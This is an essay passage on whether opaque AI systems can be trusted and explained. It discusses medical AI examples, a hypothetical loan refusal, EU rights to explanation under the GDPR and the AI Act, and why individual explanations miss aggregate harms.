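Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argued that we can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if we have good evidence from past cases. Ning Fan replied that opaque systems are not proper objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Some philosophers of medicine have tried to avoid the problem by defining trust in a machine as relying on it with little monitoring, so that a machine can be trusted without being capable of betrayal. But a doctor still has to decide how much monitoring a particular program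 needs.

Past cases are good evidence only if the next case resembles them. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded on the American market. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best, so users there could not rely on its record in the American medical system.

Doctors can sometimes avoid relying on a program's record. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers using software from the company BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other doctors warned that it could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles, especially in people with weak immune systems. The researchers accepted much of this criticism, and further laboratory tests supported their proposal. Once scientists can test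 a drug directly, it matters little how anyone thought of it. But a doctor who must act on a diagnosis today can't wait for a separate study of the patient's case. Even if the diagnosis is well supported, the patient may have good reasons to refuse the treatment.

### What "why?" asks for

A system's reliability may satisfy the people who use it but leave the people it affects without an answer. Müller points out that someone who asks "why?" about a decision often wants a justification rather than a cause. When the plumber asks why the lender refused her, she may have little interest in the model and want to know instead whether the refusal was right and whether she has grounds to object.

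*Justifiability and AI* argues that people should aim for AI systems they can justify. This seems to let the lender avoid explaining how the model works. It could instead report that 30% of past borrowers with a score like the plumber's missed payments.

If true, this may well justify the refusal to the lender, because lending at that level of risk would lose money. It is less clear that it justifies the refusal *to her*. Seven out of ten such borrowers paid on time, and she can't use the figure to show that she would have been one of them. She also can't tell from it whether the model relied on something that a lender may not use, such as her ethnic origin, because a model that did so could have exactly the same success rate. To rule this out, someone has to find out what affected the score, at least by changing the inputs and running the model again. So a decision can be justified without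 a full account of its causes, but not without some causal evidence.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision.

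The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

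Under this ruling, it would not be enough for the lender to send the plumber the model's 100,000 weights. The lender also could not cite her debts if the real reason for the refusal was her postcode, because it must explain the principles actually applied. It is less clear what a lender must do if it tries to work out those principles and fails.

A lender also can't always avoid these rules by having a clerk sign the letter. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

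Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people play a real part. It applies to most kinds of high-risk system, including the lender's. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

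Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But the planned postponement of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 also covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 86 will probably be of little use before then.

### One letter at a time

These rights mainly cover the single output. They cover the model's general behaviour only as far as the lender must describe it to explain one applicant's result, so the journalist can't use them to demand an account of how the lender treats the self-employed. They don't cover the social effect at all, so the housing minister can't use them to learn why home ownership fell.

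Kroll, who argued that no system is wholly inscrutable, gives a reason to expect this gap. A right to explanation entitles individuals to an explanation of their own case, but some harms appear only in the aggregate. Suppose 1,000 self-employed people and 1,000 employees apply to a lender, which refuses 300 of the first group and 150 of the second. Every refused applicant receives an accurate letter. Even if the journalist collected all 450 letters, she would know only that two-thirds of them went to the self-employed. The same would be true if twice as many self-employed people had applied and the lender had refused both groups at the same rate. To distinguish the two cases, she would need to know how many people in each group were accepted, but accepted applicants have no reason to ask for an explanation.

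A duty on the lender can partly fill this gap without anyone having to complain. Article 27 of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems for credit scoring to assess, before they start using them, which groups the systems are likely to affect and what harm they might do. The planned postponement covers this duty too. The assessment is only a forecast. To check it, someone would have to count refusals and acceptances in each group afterwards, and compare towns.
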